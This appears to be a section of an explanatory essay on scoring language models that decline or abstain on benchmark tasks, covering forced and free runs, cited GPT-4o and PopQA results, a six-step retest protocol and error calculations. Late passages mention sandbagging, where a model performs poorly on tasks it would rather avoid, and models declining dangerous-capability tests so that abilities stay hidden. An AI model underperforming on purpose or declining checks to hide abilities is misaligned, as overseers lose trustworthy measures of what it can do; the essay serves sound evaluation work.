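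Frequent declining does not always distort a score. In a study that Roberts and colleagues review, pigeons at first declined 55 per cent of the tests they could avoid, but they were no more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they were forced to take. The selection effect was close to zero, although it grew with further training.

Forced trials are also the right ones for setting a test's difficulty. Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, forced a third of their trials and adjusted the difficulty using only those. If they had used the chosen trials, a monkey that declined more often could have looked more able and received a harder test.

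### Forced and free runs with language models

Language models suit this design better than monkeys do, because an evaluator can give a model the same task twice without it remembering the first attempt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o this way on 1,000 four-option factual questions. In the forced run, the model had to pick an option and got 63.7 per cent right. In the free run, it could also abstain, and did so on 56.6 per cent of the questions. It got 30.0 per cent right and 13.4 per cent wrong.

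The free run alone shows only that GPT-4o's forced-attempt score would be between 30 and 87 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1 per cent, only 5.4 points above its score in the forced run, so the selection effect was small despite the low coverage. The two runs together imply that GPT-4o would have got about 60 per cent of the declined questions right. By abstaining, it avoided roughly 230 wrong answers and gave up roughly 340 right ones. A likely reason is that it answered only when its confidence was high. The researchers estimate that it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of about 77 per cent, as measured in the forced run.

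The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the prompt for the free run also included a false warning that some questions might have no right answer, and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The result therefore combines the effect of the option to decline with the effect of the warning. Second, the model's answers sometimes changed between runs. The answer it chose in the forced run was still its top choice among the four in only 82 per cent of cases, so the figure of 60 per cent is approximate. Grading the forced run's answers to only the questions that GPT-4o later declined would give a better estimate.

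Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used a version of the design that needs fewer queries. They let a model answer or say "I don't know", then asked for a best guess only on the questions it had declined. Their main prompt asked for a confidence rating, stated the points for right, wrong and withheld answers, and listed principles such as telling the truth. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The third and fourth rows are calculated from the published rates.

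| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.4% | 70.6% | 44.7% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 64.5% | 67.8% | 48.5% |
| Accuracy of best guesses on declined questions | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| Forced-attempt score from both stages | 45.0% | 54.5% | 26.9% |
| Full-set score when simply asked to answer | 45.3% | 55.5% | 30.5% |

The best guesses show how well each model chose when to answer. GPT-5 mini withheld 63.6 per cent of the answers it would have got wrong and 19.2 per cent of those it would have got right. The difference, 0.44, is Youden's J, the statistic from the biology refusal test, applied here to abstaining. GPT-4o's figures in the earlier experiment would give about 0.10, but the questions and prompts differed too much to rank the two models fairly.

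The best guesses also show that an apparent improvement isn't real. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini was right on 78 per cent of the questions it answered, 13.5 points more than in the table. But it answered only 29 per cent of the questions, and its best guesses on the rest were right about 36 per cent of the time. Counting those guesses, its forced-attempt score was about 48 per cent, only 3 points higher than with the main prompt.

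### A protocol in six steps

An evaluator can combine these designs into a procedure for an ordinary benchmark.

1. State which quantity the test should measure. Capability needs forced attempts, delivered performance needs the filters and fallbacks left on, and propensity needs free choices.

2. Fix the tasks, the prompts and the scoring rules before the first run. The rules should cover partial refusals, blank outputs, timeouts and tasks that the model accepts on a second try. The choice of prompt matters because it can determine the coverage. In *Causal Evidence*, the instructions that made GPT-4o abstain below a stated confidence had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. That is reasonable in a study of how abstention works, but in a benchmark it would let the evaluator pick the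 score.

3. Assign tasks at random to a free arm, where the model may decline, and a forced arm, where it may not. The prompts should differ only in that option. With short questions, the evaluator can run the same tasks in both arms, in separate sessions and in random order. With tasks that take hours, it may be necessary to put each one in a single arm.

4. Log who declined each task and when. The record should distinguish the model, a filter and the provider's servers, and show whether the task ended before any work began or partway through. It should also name the model version, the harness and the date, since all of them can change the refusal rate.

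5. Draw a random sample of the declined tasks and retest them. For an abstention, a request for a best guess in a new session may be enough. A refusal may call for a helpful-only variant, and a filter block for a run with the filter off. The sample must be random, because an evaluator who picked the tasks that looked easiest to unblock would bring back the selection effect that the retest is meant to remove.

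6. Report the coverage, the three scores, the worst-case bounds and a comparison on the tasks that every model attempted.

The table shows such a report for a larger version of the earlier example, in which models A and B take a test of 1,000 tasks. A attempts all of them and solves 700. B declines 400, and the evaluator retests 200 of those.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
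| Accuracy on attempted tasks | 70% | 540/600 = 90% |
| Full-set score | 70% | 54% |
| Bounds before the retest | 70% | 54–94% |
| Success on retested tasks | none needed | 70/200 = 35% |
| Estimated forced-attempt score | 70% | 54 + 0.4 × 35 = 68% |
| Bounds after the retest | 70% | 61–81% |
| Score on the 600 tasks both attempted | 450/600 = 75% | 90% |

B scores 15 points higher than A on the tasks both attempted, but its estimated forced-attempt score is slightly lower than A's. This is because A solved 250 of the 400 tasks that B declined (62.5 per cent), while B would have solved an estimated 35 per cent of them. Readers need both results to see that B is much better than A on the tasks it accepts, but not on those it declines.

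### How many declined tasks to retest

The retest can be fairly small. If a model declines a share 1 − c of the tasks, and the evaluator retests m of them and finds a success rate of q, the retest adds a standard error to the forced-attempt score of

(1 − c) · √(q(1 − q)/m).

For B, the standard error is 0.4 × √(0.35 × 0.65/200) = 0.0135, or about 1.3 points. The factor of 0.4 is the declined tasks' share of the test. Forcing the model to attempt 200 tasks drawn at random from the whole test would give a standard error of about 3.3 points, because many of those runs would repeat tasks for which the evaluator already had results.

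The formula treats the 200 tasks as a small part of all those the model might decline. If the evaluator cares only about the 1,000 tasks in this test, the error falls to about 1 point, because half of the 400 unknown results are now known. If the 1,000 tasks represent a larger set of similar tasks, the selection of tasks for the test adds error, and the total is about 1.8 points. With that larger error, B's score has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 64.5 to 71.5, compared with 54 to 94 before the retest. The new interval is still too wide to separate B from A, but it is precise enough for most purposes.

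Larger samples bring diminishing returns. Retesting 50 tasks would give an error of 2.7 points, and retesting 800 would give 0.7. If each task takes an agent a day, 50 may be the sensible choice. If a model declines only 10 per cent of a test, 50 retests with the same success rate would also give an error of 0.7 points.

A larger retest also makes it easier to tell ability from luck. In the original example, B's 14 successes on 40 declined tasks were hard to distinguish from guessing. If B were retested on 200 four-option questions and had the same success rate, it would get 70 right, against the 50 expected from blind guessing, a difference of more than three standard errors. That would be strong evidence that B can answer some of those questions without guessing, though guessing would still account for many of its successes.

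### Limits and partial remedies

Asking a model to attempt every task doesn't guarantee that it will. When Zong and colleagues simply asked for answers to factual questions, GPT-5 mini left 3 per cent unanswered and Llama 3 8B nearly 4 per cent. Refusals based on a task's content are likely to be harder to remove, and instructing the model has no effect on a filter that blocks requests before they reach it.

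Developers can use a helpful-only variant or turn off the filter, and anyone with access to a model's weights can also try altering the internal activity that affects whether it answers. *Causal Evidence* identified a pattern of activity in Gemma 3 27B that was associated with confidence. When the pattern was weakened, the model abstained on 66.5 per cent of 500 questions and got 59.2 per cent of the rest right. When it was strengthened, the model abstained on 7.0 per cent and got 53.7 per cent of the rest right. If the intervention did not change the answers themselves, the model was right on about half of the extra questions it answered when the pattern was strengthened. The method may not work on safety refusals, since the experiment tested only abstention, and even there it left some questions unanswered.

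Bounds on the forced-attempt score should account for tasks that the model still declines. Suppose B again solves 70 of the 200 retested tasks but refuses 30 of them a second time. Dividing 70 by 170 would assume that B would solve those 30 at the same rate as the rest. It is safer to calculate the score twice, counting the 30 first as failures and then as successes, which gives a range of 68 to 74 per cent before sampling error.

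A more basic worry is that forcing an attempt changes how well the model performs. A model that has just said "I don't know" may guess carelessly, and the training that makes a helpful-only variant may damage its skills. The last two rows of the PopQA table give a rough idea of the size of the problem. When Zong and colleagues combined first answers with best guesses, GPT-5 mini and Gemini scored within about 1 point of their usual results, but Llama scored 3.6 points lower. Either the request for a guess or the longer first-stage prompt may have caused Llama's drop.

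The forced arm includes tasks that the model would have attempted anyway, so the evaluator can use them to check whether forcing lowers performance. If B solves 90 per cent of those tasks when it can decline and about the same when it can't, forcing probably does little harm in general. If it solves only 80 per cent when forced, the 35 per cent from the retest is probably too low as well. A helpful-only variant should pass the same check on tasks that the ordinary model accepts. The check can miss a model that works normally on tasks it doesn't mind and poorly on those it would rather avoid. To detect that, the evaluator needs the methods for finding sandbagging, such as training the model on worked examples.

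Comparing models only on tasks they all attempted has a different flaw. Every model is scored on the same tasks, but the model that declines most often has the most influence over which tasks those are. If it declines long tasks, the comparison will contain few of them. The shared set also shrinks as models are added. If five models each attempted 60 per cent of 1,000 tasks and declined independently, only about 78 tasks would remain. If the models tended to decline the same tasks, more would remain, but they would be less typical of the full test.

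Comparing models two at a time prevents a model that declines many tasks from shrinking the shared set for all the others. An evaluator can also check how typical a shared set is by comparing the scores on that set and on the whole test for a model that attempted everything. A scored 75 per cent on the tasks it shared with B and 70 per cent on the whole test, so the shared tasks were somewhat easier, at least for A. This helps readers interpret B's 90 per cent, but it can't replace the retest, because tasks that are easy for A may be hard for B.

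Outside evaluators often lack the access that the fifth step requires. An evaluator can instead draw the random sample and have the developer, or a government institute with special access, run it and return the transcripts. The developer then can't choose which tasks count, though the evaluator must trust that it ran the right model. The developer also sees the sampled tasks, which could be unacceptable for a benchmark with secret questions. An evaluator could accept this for 200 tasks and retire them afterwards. If the developer won't cooperate, the evaluator can honestly report only a range for B, from 54 to 94 per cent, along with the log of which tasks each model declined.

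Forcing a model to retry tasks it left also takes away any protection the exit gave its interests. Asking the model's permission would not solve the problem, because the tasks it agreed to retry would no longer be a random sample of those it had left.

A compromise is to honour every exit in the free arm and keep the forced retest as small as the decision allows. Retesting 50 tasks instead of 200 doubles the standard error but spares the model 150 attempts it had tried to avoid. The evaluator could leave abusive conversations out of the retest and report bounds for them, since the welfare argument is strongest there and a precise capability score is seldom needed. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to exempt because, although a model may well want to leave them, wide bounds could hide an ability that the developer needs to guard against.
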